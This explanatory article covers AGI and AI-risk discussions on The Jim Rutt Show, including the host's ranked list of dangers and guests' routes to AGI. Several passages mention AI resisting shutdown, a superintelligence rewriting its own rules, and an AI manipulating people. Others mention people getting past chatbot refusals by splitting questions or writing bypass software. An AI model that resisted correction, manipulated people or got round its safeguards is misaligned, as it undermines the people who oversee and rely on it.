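# AGI and AI risk on The Jim Rutt Show

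## What is The Jim Rutt Show, and who are its guests and listeners?

The Jim Rutt Show is an interview podcast about science, technology and the future of economic, political and social systems. Jim Rutt, a retired American technology executive, started it in 2019 and hosted it until he died on 27 May 2026. An episode is usually a conversation of an hour or more with one guest about a book, a paper or a worldview. Artificial intelligence (AI) was a subject from the start. The second guest was Robin Hanson, an economist who has imagined a society of emulated human brains, and the third was Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who has long been trying to build a machine with general intelligence. The last episode came out on 2 June 2026. Radoxo's directory page, *The Jim Rutt Show*, then gave a total of 461 episodes, including both the numbered episodes (EP) and a parallel series, Currents.

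A few terms recur in the conversations on AI. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is about as capable as people at almost all the tasks people can do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms people, perhaps by far, at every cognitive task. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and is the basis of ChatGPT and similar systems. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers, or people in general, want it to have.

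### Rutt's career

Rutt earned a management degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1975 and made his career in information services and networks. He was involved in The Source, an early online service for home computer owners, and by 1981 he was using the phrase "snail mail" for paper mail. He went on to several financial information companies and then held the top technology post at the publisher Thomson. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Jim Rutt*, like other short biographies, lists that employer as Thomson-Reuters, a name the company took only in 2008, long after he had left.

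In 1999 he became chief executive of Network Solutions, which ran the .com, .net and .org domain names. The next year he negotiated its sale to Verisign, for $15 billion according to Virginia Tech's *Jim Rutt*. He retired in April 2001, aged 47.

Rutt went into research after he retired. The Krasnow Institute's *Jim Rutt*, a trustee's biography from George Mason University, describes him as a researcher in residence at the Santa Fe Institute, where he was applying complexity science to financial markets, social simulations and AI. A later biography from the Krasnow Institute dates the residency to 2002–2004. He went on to chair the Santa Fe Institute, stepped down in 2012 and remained a trustee, as SFI Press' *Board of Advisors* lists him. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 10*, he interviews the institute's president, David Krakauer, lists his own roles at the institute and warns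 listeners that he will probably be a little biased.

Rutt also encountered AI safety well before he started the podcast. He recalled in *EP 327* that Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, came to Santa Fe in February 2009 to give a talk on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute was a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). About two months later, Rutt was at its group house in San Jose, arguing with Salamon and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known thinker, when Hanson walked in. They argued about "foom", a very fast rise from AGI to ASI in which each AI designs a smarter successor. When Hanson came on the show ten years later, he and Rutt could draw on that earlier disagreement.

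### The Santa Fe Institute and Game B

The Santa Fe Institute (SFI) is an independent non-profit research centre in New Mexico, founded in 1984 according to its *Collins and McKinnon lead board trustees*. Most of its researchers hold their main posts elsewhere, as The Conversation's *Santa Fe Institute* explains. They study complex adaptive systems, which may be physical, computational, biological or social. In such systems, including ant colonies, markets and brains, many parts interact and adjust to one another, and the whole acquires properties that no part has alone. Researchers in the field call this emergence.

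Rutt believed emergence was a fact about the world, not just a way of speaking. In *EP 334 Worldviews*, he told the AI researcher Joscha Bach that money is a collective hallucination, but that it makes people act, and anything with that kind of power over the things beneath it is "as real as a rock". He saw language models in much the same way. As a guest in Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), he described them as simple networks that pick up short- and long-range correlations between words. He was amazed that enlarging such a simple thing produced a program that could summarise documents and seemingly express complicated thoughts.

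Game B is harder to define, partly because its supporters prefer to leave it open. It began as a name for whatever might replace the present social, economic and political order, which they call Game A and expect to destroy itself. The philosopher and chess grandmaster Jonathan Rowson, a four-time guest, quotes the movement's wiki at length in his tribute to Rutt, *Howdy on the other side*. According to the wiki, Game A runs on rivalry, which pushes costs onto outsiders, concentrates power and so creates risks to civilisation. Game B would be a cooperative order that grows because people prefer it and join freely, and that can still outcompete exploitative systems. The wiki describes it as a "flag on the hill" that many groups feel their way towards by different routes, without a blueprint.

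Rutt set out his own version in an essay on "the fifth attractor", an attractor being a state towards which a system tends to settle. As Rowson summarises it, the other four are neofeudalism, neofascism, religious fundamentalism and collapse. In one practical proposal, Rutt argued to Bach that money carries only one dimension of information, so someone buying a scarce resource might have to hand over a token specific to that resource as well as cash. Even friends disagreed about whether this amounted to a programme. A commenter under Rowson's tribute remembers a roast of Rutt at which everyone wanted to know what Game B was, beyond a meme.

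The main idea that the movement contributed to the AI episodes is the multipolar trap, a contest in which each party does something harmful because its rivals may do it first. The idea appears, sometimes under other names, in the episode summaries in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Jim Rutt Show*. The entrepreneur Kristian Rönn calls such contests Darwinian traps, and he and Rutt discussed cases from beauty filters to engineered pathogens before they got to AI. People who think this way are likely to see a race between AI companies as another example of what is wrong with Game A, and to doubt that better engineering alone will fix it.

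### The AI episodes and their guests

The table gives the main episodes on AI, with later ones from the listings on Rutt's Substack and on TuneIn.

| Episode | Date | Guest | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP2 | 2019 | Robin Hanson | What would a society of emulated brains be like? |
| EP3 | July 2019 | Ben Goertzel | Can several AI methods working together add up to AGI? |
| EP72 | 2020 | Joscha Bach | Is the mind a kind of machine? |
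| EP87 | 2020 | Joscha Bach | What is consciousness? |
| Currents 036 | 2021 | Melanie Mitchell | Why is AI so hard? |
| EP137 | 2021 | Ken Stanley | Can simulated evolution design neural networks? |
| Currents 072 | 2022 | Ben Goertzel | Which paths to AGI are open? |
| Currents 083 | early 2023 | Joscha Bach | How might people live alongside synthetic minds? |
| EP181, EP183 | March and 4 April 2023 | Forrest Landry | Does continued AI development lead to catastrophe? |
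| Currents 088 | 30 March 2023 | Melanie Mitchell | Do exams written for people measure what LLMs understand? |
| EP217 | 2023–24 | Ben Goertzel | What would it take to build AGI? |
| EP231 | 2024 | Jim Rutt, interviewed | What does Rutt himself think? |
| EP277 | 20 December 2024 | Kristian Rönn | Why does competition reward harmful acts? |
| EP278 | 2 January 2025 | Peter Wang | What should copyright look like once AI learns from everything? |
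| EP283 | 11 February 2025 | Brian Chau | What will the second Trump administration mean for AI? |
| EP284 | 13 February 2025 | Jordan Hall | How should humanity relate to advanced AI? |
| EP325 | 7 October 2025 | Joe Edelman | Can AI and institutions be aligned together? |
| EP327 | 15 October 2025 | Nate Soares | Would superhuman AI kill everyone? |
| EP330 | 22 January 2026 | Ben Goertzel | How would people and an ASI get on? |
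| EP334 | 26 February 2026 | Joscha Bach | What kind of thing can be conscious? |
| EP344 | 26 May 2026 | Lisa Buckingham | Whom should companies hire in the age of LLMs? |

The main guest from complexity science is Mitchell, a computer scientist who is a professor at SFI and co-chairs its science board. Krakauer returned in January 2026 (EP329), but to discuss his general outlook. Hall helped start Game B, and Landry, a philosopher who has also designed large software systems for the US government, is part of the same circle. Soares, MIRI's president, and Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute came from AI safety. Rönn partly belongs with them, because he worked on AI and global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before founding a carbon accounting company.

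However, people who want to build thinking machines got the most time. Goertzel and Bach each appear four times in the table, while MIRI's case for stopping gets one episode, late in the show's run. Landry also had two long episodes in the spring of 2023 to argue that the danger is certain, so the show is not a platform for optimists. But a regular listener would have heard far more about how to build AGI than about whether to build it.

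### How Rutt interviewed, and what he had at stake

Rowson remembers Rutt as thoroughly prepared, deeply sceptical, and curious about worldviews he did not share. The Whirl's *Remembering Jim Rutt (1953–2026)*, a tribute from another podcast, describes him as arguing like someone who "had lost bigger fights to better people" and enjoyed them all. Friends wrote both pieces within days or weeks of his death, so some warmth is to be expected, but the show's transcripts support their descriptions.

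The conversation with Soares is a good example. Rutt opened by saying that he took the danger extremely seriously and had signed the one-sentence public statement of 2023 that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He then challenged the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. He suggested that it exaggerates how little anyone can see inside neural networks, and invited Soares to set a "Soares threshold", a level of insight that would lower his concern at least a little. He also wondered whether models that resist shutdown are merely echoing what people have written over the centuries. When Soares spoke of human goodness, Rutt brought up the Crusades and the extermination of the Cathars, but conceded that such examples might strengthen Soares's argument, since if creatures as weak as humans can get locked into terrible beliefs, something stronger might too.

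The 2026 episodes with Goertzel and Bach belong to a series called Worldviews, in which Rutt set out to map how his guests see the universe and their place in it. He still objected when he disagreed. For example, when Bach suggested that from an agent's own point of view the future makes it act, Rutt replied that predictions of the future do. But the series was not designed to test claims about AI risk, so a weak claim could go unchallenged more easily there than in the interview with Soares.

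By then Rutt had a direct interest in the subject. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC) started work in May 2025 under its founder, Bach, with Rutt as chairman, though Rutt dated his chairmanship from June. CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* mainly asks under what conditions an artificial system could be conscious, and how anyone would know. It treats this as something to build and test, not only to debate. Rutt told Soares more bluntly that the aim was to make a computer wake up, and that if CIMC did it wrong it might be "accelerating the road to everybody dies". By February 2026 he was chairman emeritus. He told listeners so when he introduced his interview with Bach, and called Bach a colleague and Goertzel a good friend.

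Rutt may also have had a financial interest. In 2023 he told Clearer Thinking that he would probably help fund open-source language models, as he was not very worried about their misuse. He was never neutral between those who want to build AGI and those who want to stop it, but he was open about this, and it doesn't disqualify him as an interviewer.

Rutt was diagnosed with brain cancer at the end of autumn 2025, according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*. He kept recording the Worldviews series and working on a book about Game B, and in the spring he taped a conversation for Life Itself whose topics included AI and existential risk.

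### Audience and reception

The size of the show's audience is unknown, because Rutt seems never to have published download figures and the podcast directories give none. In early 2026, the Soares episode had six likes on Rutt's Substack and the Goertzel episode had ten, compared with 107 for an essay by Rutt on the new religiosity. These likes are a poor substitute for download figures, because most people hear podcasts through other apps and would never see the like button.

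Rutt liked to ask chatbots for the ten most prominent guests on his show, because he reckoned that he was at the edge of their knowledge. In 2023 GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, invented about half the names, all of them plausible. GPT-4 got nine or ten right. During a conversation with Rutt, Spencer Greenberg tried the same question about his own podcast, Clearer Thinking, and got five real guests out of ten.

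Some of the show's listeners can be identified. Rowson places the show in the "liminal web", a loose network of writers, podcasters and small organisations concerned with meaning, complexity and the state of civilisation, and calls Rutt a huge asset to it. The AI episodes also reached people who work on AI risk. After Bach's appearance in early 2023, one reader posted long extracts from the transcript, with notes, to the online forums where effective altruists and rationalists discuss the subject. The notes connect Bach's remarks to recent papers and dispute some of his remarks. Bach had contrasted language models with people, who discover that they have a body by acting on the world and noticing what happens. The reader replied that a language model also has a body of sorts, since it runs on physical processors in data centres, and that it could in principle learn that someone was about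 to erase it.

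## Which AI dangers does Rutt himself fear most?

In *Transcript of EP 231*, from an episode of 27 March 2024, Rutt ranked first the danger of a public too misinformed to judge where its society is heading, living under a system of government that dates from 1787. He placed this above the danger that AI might wipe out humanity, which he had spent most of twenty years thinking about. He reached this view gradually, and his list of dangers grew and changed as he talked to guests.

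### Foom and the date of AGI

Rutt was inconsistent about when his interest began. In 2024 he said he first heard of the danger in about 2005 but was unsure whether anyone needed to work on it. In October 2025 he traced his interest to Salamon's 2009 talk, which he called a real eye-opener. In the argument at the San Jose house that spring, he argued for foom.

Rutt's case came from cognitive science, which he was teaching himself at the time. He recalled for Soares his argument that people can hold only four to seven things in working memory, have many false memories and struggle to add three-digit numbers, so even a machine modelled on a human mind could be far more capable than a human. He also drew on his time as a phone hacker in the 1970s, when his real skill was pretending to be someone else and talking people into things they weren't supposed to do. He argued that a smart enough computer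 wouldn't need to break into other systems because it could get people to do the dirty work. By his account, Yudkowsky said that day that he could solve alignment mathematically if he had six weeks alone in his room. Soares, who wasn't there, warned that people had often misinterpreted Yudkowsky.

Rutt described foom as a chain of machines, each of which designs a smarter one. Engineers build a machine 1.1 times as smart as a person and ask it to design its replacement. The replacement is 1.3 times as smart as a person, and the machines after it are 2, 5, 100 and 1,000 times as smart. People who expect foom think this might take hours, days or a month or two, while those who expect a slow takeoff talk of years or even centuries. Rutt said he had never come across a convincing story of how humanity would survive the fast version.

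Human cognition is weak, which is a good reason to think that machines can go far beyond people. But we can't infer much from this about how quickly they will do it, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Rutt more or less conceded this to Soares when he said that the question was how hard the engineering would be.

In 2024 Rutt expected AGI in 10 to 20 years, between about 2034 and 2044, and doubted predictions of three to five. A year earlier he had told Clearer Thinking that the consensus was maybe 20 years, or as few as five if language models sped things up. When he made his 2024 estimate, ChatGPT still failed at multiplying four-digit numbers. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures, and the later end of his range now looks too cautious. In October 2025 he still doubted that language models alone would lead to AGI, but he could imagine them using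 their skill at code and scientific reasoning to find a new design that would.

### From three dangers to eight

In *Transcript of EP 183* (4 April 2023), Rutt complained that the press was muddling different dangers, and suggested to Landry that people sort them into three groups. The first was what he called Yudkowskian risk, in which an AI far smarter than people kills them. The second was people doing bad things with narrow AI. The third was that AI would speed up Game A, the present order, even if nobody misused it or built an artificial superintelligence. Landry sorted the dangers differently and put more weight on what machines need to keep themselves going.

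Soares and Yudkowsky signed the 2023 statement on extinction as Rutt did, but thought it a severe understatement.

By the time he spoke to Clearer Thinking, Rutt's list had grown to six dangers, and he added a seventh during the conversation. Some of the new ones came from Landry, including the gradual handover of decisions to machines. Another was that people would become further removed from reality as software came between them and everyone else. The seventh was that one company might get so far ahead at making films, books and videos with AI that it dominated all creative work. When Greenberg asked which he feared most, Rutt wouldn't pick one, but he put the remove from reality "pretty high" and was willing to drop Landry's idea that computers would gradually crowd out living things.

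For the 2024 episode, he had Vance Crowe, a fellow podcaster, interview him, and he went through a longer list of dangers. He called governance his eighth point, then said near the end that he had added one without renumbering and actually had nine. He described eight dangers, or nine if the multipolar trap counts as one.

### Superintelligence and misuse

He began with an ASI that enslaves or exterminates people, either out of malice or because it is pursuing something else. Rutt used the standard story, in which someone asks a machine to optimise a paperclip factory and it turns the whole earth into paperclips. He credited the story to Yudkowsky alone, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a well-known version in 2003. Crowe asked whether Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, would be enough. Rutt said they wouldn't work at all, because human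 hackers already alter programs in a computer's memory and an ASI would be vastly better at it. It could therefore rewrite any rule it disliked. He acknowledged that this assumes the machine is "somewhat willful" as well as smart.

Misuse of narrow AI scared him more in the short term, because it was already happening. He included language models in this category, although he had called them "broad AI" a few minutes earlier. His main example was China, where he said the state was combining millions of cameras with phone tracking to learn where everyone is and whom they meet. He had told Landry that such a system could send a police officer to harass anyone with a 25% chance of joining a demonstration, and that none of this required anything close to AGI. Fraud didn't require it either. He described an employee who wired $5 million after a video call with a fake version of the company's finance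 chief, and advised families to agree on a code word.

He also worried that language models could help someone make a bomb, a poison or a virus that crosses Ebola with the common cold. Companies try to make their models refuse such requests, but a user can break the problem into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. Rutt had mixed feelings about the refusals. He called them "nanny rails" when they blocked reasonable requests, and he enjoyed writing software to get round them.

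Rutt's fear of misuse seems to have grown. In 2023 he was relaxed about open models, partly because he thought nobody could stop the technology from spreading. In October 2025 he told Soares that engineered diseases might end human life before any ASI arrived, and that a campaign to ban ASI could draw attention away from that threat.

Rutt suspected that the 2024 US presidential election might go to whichever side was better at personalised propaganda written by language models, much as some people believed that Barack Obama's team had won in 2012 by understanding social media better. Donald Trump won, but nobody has shown that propaganda of this kind decided the result. This doesn't prove Rutt wrong, because the effect would be hard to show when each voter would see a different message.

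### Skills, jobs and sludge

Rutt thought AI could harm people even if they didn't misuse it. When humans began to cook, he said, they needed to chew less, and their jaws and teeth shrank. He expected language models to weaken people's thinking in a similar way. His best example was the calculator. In his experience, younger people who couldn't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads were also bad at estimating orders of magnitude, an ability they hadn't known they were giving up. Someone who always lets a model write essay outlines might likewise lose the ability to break a complicated idea into steps.

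This is plausible, but it rests on analogy and on Rutt's impressions of the young. He admitted he didn't know whether anyone could measure the decline, and suggested only that the quality of patents might fall. He was also happy to use the tools himself. Two days after ChatGPT came out, he had it write his letter of resignation from an advisory board.

Rutt was less certain about unemployment. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that most people would work no more than 15 hours a week within a century, but US unemployment had been under 4% for two years when Rutt spoke. He thought AI was more likely to increase inequality, by raising the pay of educated people who work with words and leaving those who work with their hands further behind. However, his own examples suggest otherwise, because they involve people who don't work with their hands in the sense he meant. He was worried about commercial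 artists and thought companies would soon be able to automate customer service fully. The program he had built for screenwriters cut the work on a film script from perhaps 500 hours to about 20.

He also feared for the quality of the work that remained. A blacksmith who made a nail from raw iron could take satisfaction in the whole job, while a worker in a nail factory did one small part of it. Rutt thought AI might change office work in the same way, perhaps faster.

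The "flood of sludge" was Rutt's name for material that people put online in bad faith, to hold a reader's attention just long enough to show a few ads. One example is a long recipe page that never reaches the recipe. Language models make such pages much cheaper to make, and they can produce conspiracy theories just as easily. Developers then train new models on web text, including this sludge, and Rutt wondered how that would affect the next generation.

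He thought the solution would also be AI. Each person would have an information agent that read everything first, threw out the sludge and passed on the rest, with a few surprises. He compared this to email, which spam nearly ruined in the mid-1990s until statistical filters learned to recognise it (those filters came into wide use only in the early 2000s). If a filter lets only 1% of sludge through, each piece that reaches a reader has to be 100 times as effective to pay for itself. In 2023 he expected that within about two years people would deal with the online world mainly through such agents. Agents could also strip out advertisements, and he hoped this would force websites to charge small subscriptions instead. He thought that change would remove the root of most of the evil online.

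Music offers a partial test. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and they make up only 1–3% of streams. Not every such track is sludge, but Rutt was clearly right about the flood, and right that software could filter out much of it. Deezer runs this filter, however, whereas Rutt imagined one that belonged to the listener. The small audience has not deterred producers. In 2025 up to 85% of the streams of these tracks were fraudulent, so some producers evidently don't need human attention, though Rutt's economic argument assumed that they would.

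### Traps and acceleration

Rutt said people carry on with technology they believe to be this dangerous because of the multipolar trap, which he explained first through war. No country gains from war, he said, but if one country prepares for it, its neighbours have to prepare too, and so do their neighbours. Everyone ends up armed, even if nobody wanted to fight. He saw the same pattern between the United States and China. The United States might want to slow down to avoid stumbling from AGI into ASI, but then China could get there first, and Rutt thought that worry was unfortunately partly true.

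He also applied the idea to commercial artists. They must adopt image generators, leave the business or keep only their highest-paying clients, because otherwise artists who use the tools will undercut them. This example is weaker. The artists may all wish that the tools didn't exist, but their customers benefit from cheaper pictures, as in ordinary competition, whereas an arms race has no customers who benefit.

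With Soares, Rutt described two traps that reinforce each other. Companies race for money and states race for power. The side with the stronger economy and better technology has tended to win wars at least since Prussia beat France in 1870–71, so governments have a reason to keep their companies racing. Rutt had said on Clearer Thinking that the only way out was "deep peace", in which war has become unthinkable and no country needs to grow to defend itself, but he admitted that he had no idea how to get there.

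The traps also explain why he counted speed as a danger in its own right. He believed that Game A would sooner or later destroy itself through nanotechnology, AI, global warming or an engineered virus, and he guessed roughly that this might take as long as 60 years. If AI was making everything happen twice as fast, perhaps only 30 were left. He pointed to Blackwell, a new generation of AI chips that Nvidia had announced two days before the recording. The chips were faster and cheaper, and Nvidia was also offering tools to help its suppliers design components and its customers design data centres, which would speed up every stage of the industry at once. Rutt himself wrote software at least three times faster with ChatGPT's help, so jobs that had not been worth automating now were.

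Rutt gave no calculation for the 60 years or for the halving. Both figures are guesses, and they mean little to anyone who doesn't already accept that Game A destroys itself. A programmer who works three times faster doesn't bring a pandemic forward by decades, and faster research produces vaccines and clean energy as well as weapons.

Rutt had seen part of this objection himself. In 2023 he credited the acceleration argument to the social philosopher Daniel Schmachtenberger, but said that Schmachtenberger underestimated how much AI would help people on the edges of the system, including those building alternatives to it. He pointed out that after 1977 personal computers destroyed almost every established computer company except IBM. He thought AI's help to these people might more than cancel out the acceleration of Game A. He left this point out of the 2024 episode, which made the argument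 sound much bleaker.

### Why bad government came first

When Crowe asked him to rank the dangers, Rutt said that conspiracy theories, disinformation and sludge were poisoning public discussion until people could no longer make reasonable judgements, and that a government built for the eighteenth century could not make up for it. He rated this combination the most likely cause of "a very major screw up".

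Rutt's example of what he called epistemological decay was the COVID pandemic, which he said had completely changed how people think about vaccines. He said the internet had made that possible, and that next time language models would be able to write many versions of each bad idea. He thought giving TikTok to a 12-year-old was as bad as giving them cigarettes, and he stayed off social media himself for half of every year. But he knew that most of this decay came before language models, and he blamed social media and smartphones for much of it. His evidence that society was getting worse at doing things was mainly a feeling that everything was going wrong more often.

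A better reason for his ranking is that every other danger on the list needs a collective response, such as a law against fraud, a treaty on ASI or a decision about open models. If voters can't tell what is true and politicians can't follow the subject, none of those responses will happen. Rutt told Crowe that without better governance there was very little hope of dealing with the other dangers.

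He put the chance of a US senator making intelligent decisions about his list at "damn close to zero". He said the Constitution was written for a country of three million people (the first census, in 1790, counted nearly four million), when a message from New York took five or six weeks to reach London. He could imagine people being tempted to let AI write the laws, but very much hoped it wouldn't be necessary. On The Vance Crowe Podcast he suggested liquid democracy, in which citizens either vote on an issue themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust, but he admitted it was a long shot.

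Legislatures have done better than he expected. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

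These are all state laws, and Rutt's contempt was mainly for Congress. They also don't address the questions he thought hardest for politicians, such as whether powerful models should be open or closed. Still, he had called the hope of reasonable laws mostly wishful thinking, and within two and a half years three states had passed laws setting specific duties and deadlines for the companies he worried about.

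## How do the guests think AGI could be built, and do language models lead there?

Most of the guests who wanted to build AGI thought a neural network trained on text would be at most one part of it. Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, had the most detailed plan for the other parts.

### OpenCog

Goertzel explained his system, OpenCog, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3* (15 July 2019). Its core is the Atomspace, a large network of nodes and links that holds everything the system has learned. A node or link can carry numbers, such as how likely it is to be true and how much attention it deserves. Several AI programs work on it at the same time. A logic engine draws uncertain conclusions from what is already in the network. An evolutionary program combines and varies small pieces of code and keeps the ones that work. Another program spreads attention through the network, and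 deep neural networks turn images and other data into new nodes.

Goertzel hoped this arrangement would produce what he called cognitive synergy. Suppose a neural network can't work out what is happening in a video. In an ordinary modular program, the other modules would receive only its best guess. In OpenCog, they can inspect its half-finished work. The logic engine might find an analogy, the evolutionary program might suggest new candidates, and the neural network would then try again. Perception can also help the logic engine when it is stuck. Rutt liked this because human vision seems to work similarly, with knowledge of the whole scene helping to identify the objects in it.

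However, the programs must interpret each other's unfinished work, which is hard when they are built on different mathematics. By 2022 Goertzel's team was rebuilding the system as OpenCog Hyperon, and he was trying to express all the programs as special cases of one underlying method. The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 217 Ben Goertzel on a New Framework for AGI* (2024) lists some of the results, including a new programming language called MeTTa, an Atomspace spread over many machines, and ways to connect Hyperon to language models.

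Rutt asked whether this was just old-fashioned AI, in which experts wrote rules by hand and never finished because the world has too many peculiarities. Goertzel replied that the old approach had combined logic, a refusal to deal with uncertainty, and knowledge that people typed in, and that he had kept only the logic. That is a fair defence of the design, but not evidence that it works. The uses he mentioned in 2022, in genetics research and humanoid robots, were narrow, and six weeks later ChatGPT came out with a far wider range of abilities. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Goertzel has had only a tiny fraction of the money that went into language models, but he has been working on systems of this kind since the 1990s.

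If the approach did work, it might need little hardware. In *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (EP327, 15 October 2025), Rutt recalled a rough calculation he and Goertzel made in 2015 or 2016. They estimated that a symbolic AGI, if someone could grow one instead of writing it by hand, could run at human level on about a thousand processor cores. Rutt said this would take less than a megawatt, though a thousand cores would probably draw only 10 or 20 kilowatts. He thought even a basic AGI made from language models would need gigawatts.

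Rutt's estimate of the hardware needed for AGI depended on how much of the brain's detail a machine has to copy. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 72* (2020), he guessed that $5,000 worth of computers would be enough if AGI needed only symbols. His best guess was a messy hybrid of symbols and lower-level processes, which might need a thousand powerful desktop computers, or about $1 million of hardware. Both estimates assume that somebody has already found the right design, so they give a reason to look for one but don't show that AGI is cheap.

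### Two other routes, and the case against deep networks alone

Goertzel set out two alternatives to OpenCog in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072* (18 October 2022). The conversation was about an essay he had written after Bach asked whether developers could reach AGI just by beefing up deep neural networks, and Goertzel was sure they couldn't.

Goertzel argued that these networks store an enormous number of particular patterns, along with how the patterns overlap and when each is useful, but don't condense them into short, general ideas. According to learning theory, he said, finding concise abstractions is basically the same as being able to generalise to unfamiliar situations. He gave the example of a language model that was asked how to get a big table through a small door and suggested a table saw, which is a bench with a blade sticking up through it, not a tool for sawing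 tables in half. The model's training text had included explanations of table saws, so Goertzel concluded that it was following sequences of words without building a model of the world behind them.

Goertzel's first route to AGI is OpenCog, which copies what the mind does, such as remembering and planning, but not the biology. The second route is to simulate the brain. Ordinary deep networks don't do this, because their "neurons" are very crude. Goertzel wanted more realistic ones that can behave chaotically and affect each other even when they aren't firing. He was also talking to Alex Ororbia, a researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, about replacing backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's connections. He hypothesised that the resulting networks would be more compact and would generalise better from less data. The main obstacle to full brain simulation is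 that nobody can record activity across large areas of the cortex in enough detail to see how a brain forms an abstraction.

The third route is artificial chemistry. It starts with a soup of tiny programs that act on one another to produce new programs, as molecules react to form new molecules. Evolution then acts on whatever organises itself. Rutt had come up with the same idea several times and programmed toy versions. He wanted to let the chemistry itself evolve, since life on Earth was limited to the chemistry it happened to have. Goertzel found this appealing but had moved away from it because it would probably need too much computing power.

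Neither brain simulation nor artificial chemistry has come close to a fair trial, which Goertzel blamed on commercial incentives. A company that wants more ad clicks has plenty of data and a clear measure of success, which suits deep networks, and it has little use for a machine that improvises.

### Who should own AGI?

Goertzel also cared about who would control AGI. In 2019 he said AI was mostly for "selling, spying, killing and gambling", meaning advertising, surveillance, weapons and finance. He argued that AGI may take on the same purposes if it grows out of the narrow AI of its time, so he wanted more AI for teaching, curing diseases and making art. He thought a company that succeeds early gets more money, data and computing power, which then improve its AI further. He didn't think the people running the big companies were villains.

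His answer was SingularityNET, a marketplace where anyone can offer an AI program and the programs can pay each other for services. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share, so it needs no central controller. He hoped it would become something like Linux, the free operating system, which never displaced Microsoft or Apple but runs much of the world's computing.

But an open market serves whoever pays, and the first commercial products Goertzel planned were for financial firms, which his own list puts under gambling. The concentration he feared has also continued. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind. They weaken the leaders' hold on the technology, but they come from companies rather than a self-organising market of small programs.

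### Hanson's emulated brains

Hanson's route, which he discussed in EP2 (8 July 2019), is to copy a human brain in software, which avoids having to understand intelligence. As Hanson explains in *The Age of Em*, this requires powerful computers, a scan of a particular brain that shows which cells connect to which, and a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. The result should be a program that behaves as the original person would. Someone would have to convince it that it was the copy, because its last memory would be of life as a human just before the scan.

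A designed AI might have aims that no human shares. An emulation, or "em", starts with the memories, affections and faults of a real person, so the first question is whether that person can be trusted with new powers. The greater danger is economic, because employers could copy a good worker a million times and run the copies faster than any human. In Hanson's book, competition pushes wages down to about the cost of running an em, and ordinary people have to live on what they own because they can no longer earn a living. The ems could also suffer, or be edited to be more obedient. Hanson is much less worried about designed AI, and in Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* he put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at less than 1%.

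Rutt objected that emulation is all or nothing, since half an uploaded brain is useless, and said his business experience had taught him to avoid such projects. Goertzel disagreed, saying that better scanners would help doctors long before anyone uploaded a person and that researchers could start with an insect or a rodent. But he also said that nobody was working directly on human emulation and that it needed a radical breakthrough in scanning. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram doesn't include the cell models that Hanson's method also needs.

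### Bach on minds and alignment

Bach began with a theory of what a mind is. In 2020 he described AI as an attempt to build a testable theory of how a mind could work in a universe without magic. He gave the fullest version of his own theory in an interview with Rutt in February 2026 (EP334). The brain, he said, is like the engine of a computer game. It builds a world of objects, colours and sounds, and adds meanings such as the sadness in someone's face. It also builds an observer who experiences this world, which each of us calls "I". He said that the physical universe doesn't feel like anything, and that the brain adds the sense that things are real, as it does in dreams.

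If Bach is right, consciousness depends on what a system computes, not what it is made of, so a machine could be conscious. But he treats intelligence and consciousness as largely separate, so an intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily be conscious. His example was a Waymo driverless car, which he considered highly intelligent but not conscious. Rutt had made the same point in 2023 with a toad, which is probably conscious but not very intelligent.

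In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083* (early 2023), Bach defined a sentient system as one that can make sense of what it is and what it is doing, so he was willing to call the company Intel sentient. He defined consciousness as a real-time model of one's own attention. He thought machines might never need it, since they run so much faster than neurons that they may get similar results by brute force. All this is still a theory, which the institute he and Rutt shared was meant to test.

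Bach was more open-minded about language models than Goertzel. In 2020 he considered a system that had only a huge library and its own imagination, and that tried to work out what kind of universe would make sense of all those words. He didn't know of any proof that this was impossible. By 2023 he thought something was missing. He said that one part of his own mind makes things up, much as GPT-3 did, while another part reasons from first principles and keeps track of where each idea came from. This was a good guess, because from late 2024 developers made large gains by training models to work through problems step by step and check their own reasoning.

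Bach divided existing work on alignment into three approaches and thought that all of them would fail against a sufficiently intelligent machine. The first, AI ethics, is meant to make a model's output fit human values, but users can't select their own values, whether Christian, liberal or something else. Companies instead put filters around the model, and Bach and his friends got past ChatGPT's in about an hour on the night after it came out. The second approach, regulation, is meant to limit the effects on jobs and political stability, and he expected it to favour big companies. The third, which he associated with effective altruists, is meant to reduce the danger to human existence by delaying research or keeping breakthroughs secret.

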